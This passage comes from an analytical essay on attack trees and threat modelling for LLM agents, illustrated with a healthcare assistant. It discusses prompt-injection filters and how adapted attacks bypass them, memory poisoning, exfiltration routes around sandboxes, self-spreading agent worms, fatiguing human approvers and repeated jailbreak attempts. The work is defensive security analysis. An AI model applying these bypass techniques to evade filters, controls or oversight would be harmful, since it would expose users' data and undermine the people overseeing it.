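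Changing the complexity from low to high summarizes these results poorly, because all three filters would get the same new value even though one let through more than twice as many attacks as another. "High" is also doubtful for an attack that somebody can prepare with a rented model in six rounds and then reuse against other users. If the analyst leaves the complexity low, the branch's score stays at 3.89 with or without a filter.

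The filters did worst when the user left the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. For these requests, adapted attacks on GPT-4o-mini got past PIGuard 54.2 percent of the time, compared with 17.3 percent when the request specified everything. The attacker can write the injection as one more item on the list, which doesn't look like an attack. A clinician who asks an assistant to carry out the steps in a referral letter gives an attacker the same opportunity.

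With PIGuard and ProtectAI, the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed also fell by a quarter to a half, because the filters removed harmless content that the agents needed. Nagaraja and Bahsi put filters at cost level 2 or 3, but their scale has no separate entry for work the assistant can no longer do.

### Limiting what a misled model can do

Some injections will mislead the model, so another group of defenses restricts what can happen afterward. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

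In one example, a user asks an assistant to e-mail today's schedule to the user's boss. Before opening the calendar, the assistant commits to a fixed plan to read today's entries and then send one e-mail to the boss's address. Instructions hidden in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but they can still change what the e-mail says.

In CaMeL, a design from 2025, one model turns the user's request into a program without seeing any outside text. A second model reads the outside text but has no tools, and its results go into variables that the first model can pass on but not read. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that a related system, FIDES, lets the planning model read a variable but then restricts the model's later actions.

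Both systems rely on information-flow control, which labels data and keeps the labels attached as the agent uses it. Anything the agent derives from untrusted data is also untrusted. *Flowsh* (2026) gives the basic integrity rule, which allows an action only if the model's decision to take it depends exclusively on trusted sources. A second rule allows data to leave only if every recipient is entitled to read it. In the OpenClaw case where a malicious customer e-mails support, the second rule would stop the agent from sending that customer other people's records.

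*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared such rules, in a small test, with a prompt that told the agent not to leak data. One rule blocked outgoing e-mail once both untrusted input and sensitive data had reached the agent. All five attacks succeeded against the prompt, and none succeeded against the rule. In the larger test by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but it also reduced ordinary task completion the most on four of the five models.

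These defenses can make human approval less work, which matters for a control at cost level 4. An agent needs approval only for actions that its rules don't already permit. Kolluri and colleagues found that even a basic version cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 on one benchmark, without reducing the number of completed tasks. Users can also approve a source instead of each action. If an e-mail contains ten tasks, the user can check the e-mail once instead of approving ten actions. Approvers should also get less tired when they have fewer requests to review.

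These defenses belong on the step that the healthcare trees leave out, where the misled assistant acts:

```
Harmful action through planted text  (SAND)
    the text enters a source that the assistant reads
        defense: restrict who can edit the source
    the model follows the text
        defense: filter the input
            attack: reword the text until it passes
    the assistant carries out the action
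        defense: control the action  (OR)
            block actions that depend on untrusted text
                attack: get the text labeled as trusted
            require a clinician's approval
                attack: wear the approver down with requests
```

The attack on labels should have its own node because everything above it depends on correct labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) mentions that a system might relabel a document as trusted after an off-the-shelf injection classifier has checked it. An attacker who can fool the classifier could then get past the information-flow rules.

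CaMeL and FIDES also treat the user as trusted, so they don't stop someone who has hijacked a clinician's account. They control actions, but the harm under G1 may come from the advice itself. If a poisoned database entry gives the wrong dose, the assistant can repeat it without taking any further action. Blocking every answer that depends on outside text would prevent this, but it would also make the database useless. For advice, the hospital still needs to control who edits the source and have a clinician check the answer.

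When the harm requires an action, the propositional reading fits these defenses better than a change in CVSS values. If the rules and labels are correct, the defense closes the indirect path, and the direct path alone determines the branch's score. Hardening all five preconditions lowers that score to 1.62. The branch stays at 3.89 through the indirect path if the hospital hardens only the preconditions and anyone can plant text, and through the direct path if it controls only the actions that depend on untrusted text.

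## Threats and concrete attacks as nodes

Whether a defense closes a path depends on what the protected node represents. Nagaraja and Bahsi describe their nodes in two ways. In their discussion, they write that "each tree node defines a threat rather than an attack", so their attack paths could equally be called threat paths. They keep the term "attack path" because readers know it. But in their section on scoring, each leaf is a concrete attack step, such as user hijacking, unvalidated shared context or task injection.

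A threat is a class of harm that many attacks could cause. A concrete attack is a specific way to cause that harm through a named channel of a particular system. Memory poisoning is a threat in which false content gets into the information an assistant stores and changes what the assistant does later. At least three concrete attacks on the healthcare assistant would fit that description. The ratings here are invented and assume network access and low complexity.

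| Concrete attack | What the attacker needs | E |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder overwrites a patient's allergy entry in the orchestrator's memory | High privileges | 1.23 |
| A user tells the assistant something false, and it stores the claim in a memory shared with other users | An ordinary account | 2.84 |
| An outsider plants a claim in a web page, and the assistant saves it while helping somebody else | No account, but an innocent user's request | 2.84 |

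By these definitions, none of Nagaraja and Bahsi's three examples is a concrete attack. User hijacking and task injection are threats, because Nagaraja and Bahsi give no channel for either. Unvalidated shared context is a missing control.

The method needs both descriptions, the threat and the concrete attack, because CVSS rates individual flaws and a system at the design stage has none to rate yet. Each threat therefore has to be given the score of a concrete attack. The argument against this has five premises, some of which have better replies than others.

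### Easy and hard attacks under one label

Oliveira and colleagues start from the premise that a probability or a difficulty belongs to a specified type of event. They point out that an individual event can't have a probability, and that many nodes in published attack trees don't describe events. For example, one tree for an industrial control system has nodes labeled "Database" and "Workstation".

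The node labels in the healthcare trees also mix different kinds of things. "Malicious user" is a person, "lack of isolation" is a state of the system, and session hijacking is a type of event. One branch of G3 is called "External Tool/API Dependency", which describes any assistant that uses outside tools, even if nobody attacks it. An analyst can fix most of these labels by rewriting them as events, such as "an authorized user submits harmful instructions".

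An overly broad node is harder to fix. A broad threat is a type of event, so it can have a probability in principle, but the estimate depends on which attacks the analyst has in mind. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested attacks that plant a false memory for a later request to retrieve. The rates it reports cover the whole chain, from planting the memory to its effect.

| Aim of the attack | Later request close to the planted memory's purpose | Later request unrelated to it |
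|---|---|---|
| Change the model's behavior | 41.0–73.9% | 0.0–1.0% |
| Change the agent's actions | 3.0–66.0% | 0.0–5.0% |

All of these attacks are memory poisoning, and no single number describes them.

An attacker will choose the easiest attack in the class, so a threat node should have that attack's score rather than an average. Nagaraja and Bahsi do something similar when they take the most exploitable of several candidate CVEs. This rule is sensible for an OR gate, and a threat node is in effect an OR gate with its children left out of the tree.

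A drawback of this reply is that most broad threats have at least one easy member, which is one reason the healthcare scores cluster. The easiest member also has to be possible in the system under analysis. An earlier attack that poisons memory through ordinary queries reportedly got its entries stored more than 95 percent of the time and achieved its aim more than 70 percent of the time on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) objects that those tests largely used idealized or controlled settings. An analyst who copied the figures into a hospital's tree would be assuming that the hospital's assistant works under the same conditions.

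### Scores from other products

A CVE describes one existing flaw in one product, so at best it represents one member of the class. Its exploitability rating measures how easily an attacker could use that flaw, but not whether the healthcare assistant will have a similar one. Choosing the most exploitable CVE doesn't make the score an upper limit, because the candidates include only flaws that somebody has found, recorded and rated.

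The matching procedure has another weakness. Nagaraja and Bahsi require the CVE to involve a comparable attacker position, privilege level and need for user interaction, which are three of the four values the CVE is supposed to supply. The analyst must therefore decide these three before choosing the CVE, so the CVE determines only the attack complexity. For an execution step, the majority rule then overwrites the complexity as well. Applied strictly, the procedure scores an execution step entirely from the analyst's own judgments and the labels of the preconditions.

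Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that without such a large body of data, the numbers would be inherently vague. Their reply has some merit. A named CVE is better than an unexplained "3 out of 5" because it shows that a similar flaw has occurred in a real product, and a reviewer can look it up and dispute the match. But the score is still expert judgment with an example attached, and analysts should label it that way in the tree.

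Closer stand-ins are becoming available. Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, found no standard equivalent of the CVE catalogue for language models and started their own database. Each record includes the attack procedure, the model version, the type of tool the model can use, the tool's permissions and the attack's success rate. One record describes an attack on Llama3-Instruct-8B with read and write access to an outside interface. An analyst can check whether the planned assistant has the same model and permissions, which is a much closer comparison than "a similar attack surface". But such a record loses much of its value when the provider replaces the model.

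### Whether the children fit the parent

The third premise is that a node's children achieve its goal and cover every way of achieving it. Nobody can check this without a description of the system.

*Attack trees: a notion of missing attacks* (Pinchinat, Fila and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a burglar who must deactivate an alarm and pass through a door. An AND gate allows either order, but some alarms can only be switched off from outside, and others only by someone who has just come in. A generic tree therefore contains "extra" attacks that would fail in a given building. An analyst who has one kind of alarm at home might instead draw a SAND gate, which fixes the order, and the tree would then have "missing" attacks in a building with the other kind.

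*Is my attack tree correct?* (Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy, 2017) turns this into a formal test. It models the system as a set of states with the possible steps between them. Each node has a start condition and an end condition instead of a short label. An attack on the node is any sequence of steps that leads from a state meeting the first condition to a state meeting the second. The analyst first discards any tree with a goal that no sequence can achieve, then compares the sequences that achieve the parent with those that achieve its children, combined according to the gate.

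| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| Meet | At least one sequence achieves both the parent and the combined children |
| Under-Match | Every sequence that achieves the combined children also achieves the parent |
| Over-Match | Every sequence that achieves the parent also achieves the combined children |
| Match | Under-Match and Over-Match both hold |

In their example, an attacker wants to reach a safe in Room 2 without a camera detecting him. He can climb through a window if it is open, or go through two locked doors and switch off the camera on the way. Suppose the room also has a roof window that the tree leaves out. Every attack in the tree still works, so Under-Match holds, but Over-Match fails because the tree is missing the route through the roof window.

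Under-Match can fail too. The door route is an AND of "camera off" and "in Room 2". If the building lets the attacker go back and forth, he could walk past the live camera into Room 2, return to switch the camera off, and enter the room again. He would meet both conditions, but the camera would already have recorded him.

The healthcare trees satisfy neither Under-Match nor Over-Match. Under-Match fails because model extraction counts as achieving G1, even though it doesn't change anyone's treatment. The prompt injection branch as published has no separate route for planted text, so Over-Match fails. Under-Match is enough for finding a vulnerability, because every attack in the tree is then real. Audinot and colleagues recommend Over-Match for designing countermeasures. Without it, a hospital could block every attack in its tree and still be vulnerable to one the tree omits.

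A computer can check all four properties for OR and SAND gates in time polynomial in the size of the system model, but checking Meet or Under-Match for AND gates is intractable in the worst case. The system model can also be very large. Even the small building has one variable with three values and seven with two, giving 3 × 2⁷ = 384 combinations. A language model can receive almost any text, so the analyst would have to reduce the language model to a few states, such as "has followed planted instructions", and allow a step into that state whenever it reads outside text.

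Oliveira and colleagues object that a system model only moves the ambiguity from the tree to the model, which somebody also has to write and interpret. They are right that the test can't catch an error in the model. Writing down start and end conditions is still useful, because it makes the analyst specify what "memory poisoning" would change.

Gates can be ambiguous as well. In the PIN tree, a cryptoattack is an AND of intercepting transactions and the use of weak encryption, and Oliveira and colleagues list six possible readings of that gate. The two conditions might be the parts of a cryptoattack, so that having both is a cryptoattack by definition, or they might be its causes, in which case an attacker could have both and still fail to decrypt anything. OR gates in the healthcare trees have a similar ambiguity. Disguised text is a kind of direct injection, while a hijacked account is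 a means of controlling the prompt channel. A defense against all direct injection therefore covers disguised text, but a defense of accounts doesn't cover the other means of controlling the channel.

What counts as success also needs a definition. Mantel and Probst (2019), in *On the Meaning and Purpose of Attack Trees*, observe that the usual formal definitions describe the attacker's actions at the leaves without satisfactorily connecting them to the goal at the root. They identify three choices:

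- **Purity:** whether other people's actions may come between the attacker's steps. In the drug database attack, a patient has to ask a question.
- **Persistence:** whether the goal must stay achieved. A nurse may correct a false allergy entry five minutes later.
- **Causality:** how certain the analyst must be that the attack produced the result. The model might have recommended the wrong drug anyway.

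Oliveira and colleagues suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that two people who separately draw a tree for the same scenario will produce completely different trees. "Completely" is probably too strong for analysts who start from the same data flow diagram and checklist. Still, Nagaraja and Bahsi use different gates for the conditions for model poisoning in their two papers, even though both papers cover the same system.

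The main reply to this third premise is that it applies to every hand-drawn tree. Audinot and colleagues accept that such trees rarely have the Match property, and treat Meet as the minimum. Van hamme and colleagues, whose trees have concrete leaves, also say that the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues limit how complete those trees can be. A broad node such as "False content gets into memory" covers routes that nobody has thought of yet, so a tree of threats is more likely to satisfy Over-Match than a tree of named attacks. It is less likely to satisfy Under-Match, because some of what it covers won't work in the system.

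### One attack under several nodes

Threat classes overlap. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, normally adds one malicious passage to a tool's output during an agent's first task. The agent later writes its memory of the session. The attack begins as indirect prompt injection and continues as memory poisoning, two threats that belong to different branches of G1.

Wideł notes that when two nodes have the same label, the analyst has to decide whether they are one event or two instances. When the labels differ, the analyst may not notice that the nodes could be the same event. For example, "prompt injection" describes how an attack works and "memory poisoning" describes what it alters, so one attack can easily be both.

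Counting an attack under two nodes doesn't change the score of an OR gate if the attack has the same score in both, because the gate takes the maximum of its children. But the scores can be wrong when a defense is attached to only one of the nodes. Suppose the hospital adds a filter to tool outputs and attaches it to the prompt injection node. The filter also screens passages that would have ended up in memory, but the memory poisoning node keeps its old score, so the tree understates the filter's effect. The overlap also matters in any calculation that treats the two nodes as independent.

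Consistent naming would remove part of the overlap. If every node described what the attacker alters, the benchmark's attack would appear once, as an altered tool output that leads to an altered memory. Labels taken from OWASP or ATLAS are not consistent in this way, because those catalogues mix methods and targets.

### Defenses that stop part of a threat

The last premise is that a defense may stop some attacks in a class, but an attacker can still achieve the node through the others. I think this is the most serious of the five, because the main purpose of the trees is to compare defenses.

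For the orchestration branch, Nagaraja and Bahsi propose restricting who can write to shared memory and checking the integrity of data passed between stages. Both controls work against memory poisoning by an intruder who overwrites an entry, but not against a planted web page that leads the assistant to write the false entry itself. The assistant has valid permission to write, and the integrity check confirms only that nobody has changed the entry since.

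*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found the same problem with OWASP's labels. Among the five documented attacks it compared, two of which were real incidents, attacks with the same label arose in different layers of the system and needed defenses that didn't overlap. Five selected attacks can't establish how common this is, but they do show that a label is an unsafe basis for choosing a control.

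MATRA gives numbers for a scenario in which a malicious customer's e-mail makes the OpenClaw agent send out other customers' records. The attacker is highly likely to manipulate the model whatever the developer does, because the agent is supposed to read customers' mail. Whether the data gets out depends on the available routes, and Van hamme and colleagues rate how likely each is to work against the controls in place.

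| Route out of the system | No sandbox | Sandbox | Sandbox, limited recipients and sanitized output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network command from the agent's shell | High | Low | Low |
| E-mail through the agent's message tool | High | High | Low |
| Image that the chat application loads by itself | High | High | Low |
| Link that somebody has to click | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| **Risk of the scenario** | **9** | **9** | **3** |

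The sandbox cuts off the shell's network access, but the message tool and the chat application run outside it, so the risk stays at 9. It falls to 3 only when the developer also limits who can receive the agent's e-mail and removes from the agent's replies any addresses that could carry data. With only two of the three controls, one route would stay open and the risk would remain at 9.

Suppose the tree had a single node, "data exfiltration", with the sandbox attached as a defense. In the simplest reading of an attack-defense tree, the sandbox would close the node. Under the healthcare papers' convention, an analyst might raise the attack's complexity from low to high, which lowers exploitability from 3.89 to 2.22 and the base score from 7.5 to 5.9. Either way, the tree would show an improvement even though the sandbox did not affect the attacker's easiest routes.

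Even the refined tree may understate the risk. Van hamme and colleagues mention that the agent's browser also runs outside the sandbox, and neither of the two added controls restricts which addresses it opens. If a manipulated agent could send records out through the browser, the risk would still be 9. The score of 3 also depends on every route taking more than minimal skill. In MATRA's table, a route that suits the attacker's skill well but rarely works has a moderate likelihood, which would make the risk 6.

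Analysts who use threat nodes can adopt a stricter rule in which a control lowers a threat's score only if it covers every known attack in the class. Otherwise, the node keeps the score of the easiest remaining attack. This rule would have kept the single exfiltration node at its original score. But to apply it, the analyst has to list the attacks, so the node then represents a set of concrete attacks as well as a threat.

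### The case for threat nodes

A tree of threats can inform design decisions when the team has only a diagram of the system. These decisions include whether patients share a memory, whether the orchestrator can order a procedure by itself, and whether outside text reaches the same model that calls the tools. An analyst who waits for concrete attacks may have to wait until the system is built, when the most effective changes are hard to make. Nagaraja and Bahsi make this point against attack graphs, which depend on deployment details that often don't exist until late in development.

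A coarse tree can also show where one control would cover a whole class of attacks. For example, if the orchestrator always reads allergies from the patient's record and never from its own memory, all three attacks on the false allergy entry fail, along with any others that work by changing the stored copy. The team doesn't need to know how the false entry would get into memory. Someone could still alter the patient's record, but that is a different threat with its own controls.

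Concrete attacks also go out of date. A new model may resist the wording that worked last year and be vulnerable to something else, but the assistant will still treat its own memory as trusted until somebody redesigns it. A tree of only known attacks encourages a team to block them one by one.

The first two premises still undermine the scores on threat nodes, because the early-design argument doesn't answer them. It does answer much of the third, since incompleteness is a problem for any tree. The diagram still helps a team decide where controls should go, provided that nobody credits a control with stopping a whole class of attacks without checking each attack in it.

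### Refining a threat node

Once the team has chosen a memory system, it can replace the threat with the channels that exist in that system. The data flow diagram shows which components write to the memory. Each of these components becomes a child node, and the steps that every route shares stay above or beside these nodes.

```
A false allergy entry changes a prescription  (SAND)
    a false entry gets into memory  (OR)
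        an intruder overwrites the entry
            defense: restrict who can write to the memory
        a user's false claim enters a shared memory
            defense: give each patient a separate memory
        the assistant saves a claim from outside text
            defense: bar outside text from the allergy field
        any other route
    the assistant retrieves the entry for a later question
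    the model relies on the entry
        defense: read allergies from the patient's record
```

Each defense is now attached to the attacks it covers. The leaf "any other route" stands for attacks the tree doesn't list, and it should keep the old threat's score until the team has a reason to change it. With that leaf, the first three defenses can't lower the score of the OR gate, although they may still be worth having. The last defense doesn't change the OR gate either, but it can lower the score of the root, because every route passes through the step it protects.

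Retrieval and reliance are the assistant's actions, not the attacker's. Mantel and Probst would call this an exploit tree because its leaves include other actors' actions. Pinchinat and colleagues account for such actions with "weak" AND and SAND gates, which allow an attack to require actions that the attacker doesn't control and the tree doesn't list.

The team can then replace borrowed scores with test results. *MemoryDojo* reports separate success rates for inserting a malicious passage, retrieving it later and affecting a later task, which correspond closely to the three steps of this tree. It covers five memory systems that store information in different forms, such as linked notes, extracted facts and graphs of entities. The team could run similar tests on its own system before and after adding a defense. These would show if separate memories stop retrieval but not insertion, which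 changing a complexity rating from "low" to "high" would not.

### Attack graphs of deployed systems

Once the system is running, a program can find some of the attack routes by using a description of the system's configuration to generate an attack graph of its states and exploits. Gandhi and colleagues adapted MulVAL, an open-source attack-graph generator for conventional networks, to applications in which several agents work together.

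Their program needs facts about the application: which agents receive input from users, which tools each agent can run, which agents pass data to each other and through what kind of memory, and which outside services they contact. It also needs each agent's model and version, so that it can look up known vulnerabilities. Rules written by people describe how one condition leads to another. These two are simplified inventions in the same style:

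```
misled(B) :- misled(A), sends(A, B), injectable(B).
leak(B)   :- misled(B), reads_records(B), sends_email(B).
```

The part before the symbol holds if everything after it holds. Under the first rule, agent B is misled if A is misled, A sends its output to B, and B's model is open to injection. Under the second, a misled agent that can read records and send e-mail can leak those records. Suppose a customer's message misleads an agent that sorts mail, and that agent passes a summary to another that can read the records and send e-mail. The program applies the rules in turn and finds the leak without anyone drawing the path. If the developer removes the second agent's access to e-mail, the program no longer finds the leak.

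Gandhi and colleagues tried this on a trip planner and an automated e-mail responder, and generated graphs of multi-step attacks that they had carried out on test applications. These graphs show that the rules can express such attacks. They are weaker evidence that the program would discover attacks its developers hadn't thought of, because it can combine only the techniques in its rules.

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) describes a graph built from an actual OpenClaw installation. Its inputs include the agent's code, configuration files, prompt templates, tool descriptions, knowledge sources and storage settings. Unlike a design-stage tree, the graph also records what the agent does when it runs, so an auditor can start from a suspicious event and trace whether it affected later decisions, stored memory or other agents.

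Some connections in these systems don't appear in any configuration file. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) studied tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside software. Developers register the tools independently, and the model or the user decides during a task which tools receive the output of others. The study's scanner graphed these possible dependencies across 10,121 servers and 90,200 tools, and separated the problems it confirmed by running them in a sandbox from those it only reported. A confirmed finding is much better evidence for a leaf than a CVE from another product.

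Attack graphs take a lot of time and computer memory to generate, so many generators assume that an attacker never loses a privilege once gained (Li, 2025, *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters*). But an attacker can lose a privilege when a session token expires or when somebody corrects a false memory. Audinot and colleagues, who were developing a tool to generate attack trees from system models, concluded from experience that people would have to do some of the work.

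The tree is still useful once the graph exists, because the graph doesn't determine which losses matter to the hospital. The analyst can place each route from the graph under the threat it realizes. If a route doesn't fit under any threat, the tree is missing an attack and needs a new branch. The analyst can also keep threats that have no route and leave them unscored, since the next change to a tool, a permission or the model may create a route.

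## What the tree structure leaves out

A tree can give a wrong answer even if every leaf is a concrete attack and every score comes from a test of the actual system. In a tree, each node has one parent, no path leads back to an earlier step, every step happens once, and an attacker wants to reach the root. Systems built on language models often violate all of these assumptions, and they also change quickly.

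### One act under several nodes

When one act serves two purposes, the analyst has to put it in the tree twice. Kordy and Wideł (2018), in *On quantitative analysis of attack–defense trees with repeated labels*, studied how this affects the usual calculation from the leaves upward. They use the bank-account tree in which one fake website collects both the user name and the password. With only the cheapest options, the tree and its costs are:

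```
Steal money from an account  (OR)
    through a cash machine  (AND)
        learn the PIN: eavesdrop 20, install a hidden camera 75
        steal the card 60
        withdraw cash 10
    through online banking  (AND)
        get the user name: phishing 70
        get the password: phishing 70
        log in and make a transfer 10
            defense: code sent to the owner's phone
                attack: steal the phone 60
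```

The cash machine route costs 20 + 75 + 60 + 10 = 165. The online route costs 70 + 10 + 60 = 140, which makes it the cheapest attack, because the attacker builds the fake website only once. The tree calculation counts the website twice, so it gives the online route a cost of 70 + 70 + 10 + 60 = 210 and the root a cost of 165. A bank that relied on this calculation would protect its cash machines first, when it should start with phishing.

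Kordy and Wideł proved that repeated nodes don't cause this error if the scoring rule meets the usual conditions on order, grouping and distribution, and an AND gate that combines a value with itself returns the same value. The minimum meets the last condition, since min(70, 70) = 70, but sums and products don't. The minimum and maximum rules in the healthcare trees and MATRA therefore avoid the error. The majority adjustment in the healthcare trees doesn't, because it counts a repeated precondition more than once.

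For costs, Kordy and Wideł run the calculation once for each combination of repeated acts that the attacker might use. In each run, the repeated acts in the combination have zero cost and the other repeated acts have infinite cost. The analyst then adds the actual cost of each act in the combination once at the end. The bank tree has one repeated act, so it needs two runs, which give 140 with phishing and 165 without. Each additional repeated act doubles the number of runs, unless every attack needs that act. Ten repeated acts can take 1,024 runs, and twenty can take more than a million.

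Wideł merges the repeated nodes into one node with several parents, which turns the tree into a directed acyclic graph (a diagram whose arrows never form a loop). The analyst then has to attach each countermeasure only once.

Before merging two nodes, the analyst has to decide whether they represent the same act. A burglar who enters and leaves through the same door uses it twice, so those are two acts. Planted text is harder to classify. One e-mail might tell the OpenClaw agent to look up customer records and then send them out. The attacker writes the e-mail once, so that effort counts once. But the model may follow the first instruction and refuse the second, so its two responses are separate events, though probably related.

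### Dependence between different nodes

Kordy and Wideł describe repeated nodes as the strongest kind of dependence and leave weaker kinds for later work. Their example of a weaker kind is password guessing, which is usually faster for an attacker who knows the victim. In systems built on language models, dependence often comes from several components using the same model.

Suppose a leak requires two agents to follow planted text, and both run on the same model. There is an even chance that the model is weak against this type of text. Each agent follows the text 90 percent of the time if the model is weak and 10 percent of the time if it is strong. Either agent alone therefore follows it half the time, but their failures tend to coincide:

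| What the attacker needs | Actual probability | If the agents were independent | Minimum or maximum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents to follow the text | 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| At least one agent to follow it | 1 − (0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9²) = 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A Bayesian network can represent this shared cause. It is a directed acyclic graph in which every node has a table of its probabilities for each combination of its direct causes' values. In the example, the model's weakness would be a node with arrows to both agents.

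The network can also update its probabilities using evidence from a running system, which an ordinary tree has no rule for doing. If the first agent is caught following planted text, the probability that the model is weak rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability that the second agent will follow such text then rises from 0.5 to 0.82.

This idea already exists in network security. According to the survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), Liu and Man proposed Bayesian attack graphs in 2005, and later versions added nodes for defenses. These graphs are hard to fill in because each node needs a probability for every combination of its causes. A node with five yes-or-no causes needs 2⁵ = 32 probabilities, and a hospital planning an assistant would have to guess most of them. It may be more practical to model only a few important shared causes, such as a common model or a common filter.

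### Memory and agents that pass text on

A Bayesian network can't contain loops either, but an assistant with memory often has them. The assistant may save part of a planted text, and a later session may read it and save it again. In a system with several agents, one agent's output can become another's input and eventually return to the first.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes earlier research on both kinds of spread, including contamination between users of a shared agent and attacks that copy themselves from agent to agent. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) combines them in an attack that persists in files that agents load in later sessions and spreads between agent platforms without human action.

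An analyst can fit a loop into a tree by unrolling it, which means drawing a new copy of the steps for each round. The first copy might end with a poisoned memory, and the second might begin with the agent reading that memory. This works if the analyst cares about a fixed number of rounds, but the tree has to be extended for each further round.

Researchers who build Bayesian attack graphs have the same problem. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020) explains that removing the loops while keeping every path requires listing all paths from every possible starting point, using each node only once per path. If every agent can write to every other, there are 16 such paths between two given agents in a group of five, and 109,601 in a group of ten. *Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2016) keeps all the paths but limits the size of the graph by grouping attack nodes, among other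 measures. Other researchers use data flow analysis to compute the same probabilities without listing every path.

Using each node once per path makes sense if an attacker who controls a machine gains nothing by taking it over again. It is less suitable for agents, because people clean up poisoned memories and the attacker can then gain by infecting the same agent again. Suppose agent A infects agent B, and the owner then deletes the false entry from A's memory. B's next message can infect A again. The unrolled graph omits the path from A to B and back to A, so the analyst has to start a new analysis from B to find the danger.

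Unrolling also doesn't show how many systems an attack will reach. Suppose each infected mail assistant writes to ten new assistants, and each of those has a 20 percent chance of becoming infected. Each infection then causes two more on average, and after five rounds the expected total is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63. If a filter lowers the chance to 8 percent, each infection causes an average of only 0.8 more, and the expected total never exceeds five. Because the filter can stop the whole outbreak while reducing each assistant's risk by only 60 percent, the defender has a reason to model the spread separately from the tree.

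MATRA shows that a tree can end too early even with one agent. Poisoning long-term memory is the root of its own tree and has only a moderate impact. But an attacker can later use the poisoned memory to manipulate the model, and manipulating the model is the first objective of every other adversarial scenario. The analyst can connect the trees by adding poisoned memory as a vector in each of them. Van hamme and colleagues tested MATRA only on a single agent and say that spread between agents may require extensions to the method.

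### Models that follow an attack stage by stage

Another approach is to follow an attack through time. A kill chain lists the stages that an attack typically passes through. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for attacks that begin with prompt injection. It calls these attacks promptware because they resemble malware. Schneier, who popularized attack trees, is one of the paper's four authors.

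| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's instructions reach the model |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model to do what it would normally refuse |
| Reconnaissance | The instructions make the model look for useful data and tools |
| Persistence | The instructions remain available for later sessions |
| Command and control | The compromised application fetches new instructions from the attacker |
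| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or applications |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data, moves money or causes other harm |

Brodt and colleagues examined 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The three from 2023 had two or three stages each and included no persistence or lateral movement. In the full table of cases, 17 have some form of persistence and 11 have lateral movement. The abstract counts at least 21 attacks with four or more stages and the introduction at least 15, but the table supports the higher figure. Many of the cases are studies, so the trend toward more complex attacks reflects what researchers chose to demonstrate as well as what attackers can do.

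The chain helps check whether a tree covers every stage of an attack. The healthcare trees include initial access and some forms of persistence, but none of their fifteen main branches covers spread to another assistant. They also have no node for command and control, which lets an attacker send new instructions and change the goal after the break-in. An analyst who scored the original text only for leaking records would miss what later instructions might do.

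Brodt and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of persistence that a single "poisoned memory" node would combine. Text in an old e-mail or document becomes active only if a later request retrieves it. Text in a memory that the application always loads enters every later session. Only the first kind needs a separate retrieval step with its own probability.

A kill chain can't replace the tree, however. It has no gates, so it doesn't show which alternatives are open at each stage or which conditions the attacker needs together. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can also skip or merge stages. For example, reconnaissance and command and control are both optional, though command and control requires persistence. The chain doesn't solve the problem of loops either, because lateral movement starts a new chain at the next victim. An analyst can reasonably combine the two by using the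 stages as a checklist and drawing a small tree for each stage that applies.

### Attackers who try again

A language model can respond differently to the same text, so an attack that fails once may work later. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attack that works 17.8 percent of the time should succeed at least once in ten attempts with probability 1 − 0.822¹⁰ ≈ 0.86, and at least one success in 200 attempts should be practically certain.

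The 17.8 percent figure comes from tests in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat. It is the success rate of a single attempt when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6 percent, well below the formula's prediction, which reaches about that level after eight attempts. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1 percent. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, so a leaf also needs to specify where the model is working.

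The gap probably exists because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose an attack works 20 percent of the time on half of all tasks and never on the rest. The average success rate is 10 percent, and the formula turns that into an 88 percent chance of success within twenty attempts. The actual figure is 49 percent, because more attempts don't help on the tasks where the attack never works.

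Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation directly. They assume that success probabilities across harmful requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds is then approximately:

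```
success after N attempts = 1 − C × N^(−α)
```

C and α depend on the attack, the model and the method of judging success. If α is 0.5, a hundred times as many attempts reduce the remaining failures to a tenth. A larger α means that repeated attempts pay off faster. (The paper says the opposite in one passage, but its equations give this result.)

Feng and colleagues tested the method with 159 harmful requests, three jailbreak methods and two models. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The comparison method, which applied the independence formula to each request's observed success rate, had an average error of 12.04 points and usually underestimated the success rate. If a request has no successes in 100 attempts, this method predicts that it will never succeed. But an attack that works once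 in 500 attempts on average will usually fail 100 times in a row, and it still has an 86 percent chance of working at least once in 1,000 independent attempts.

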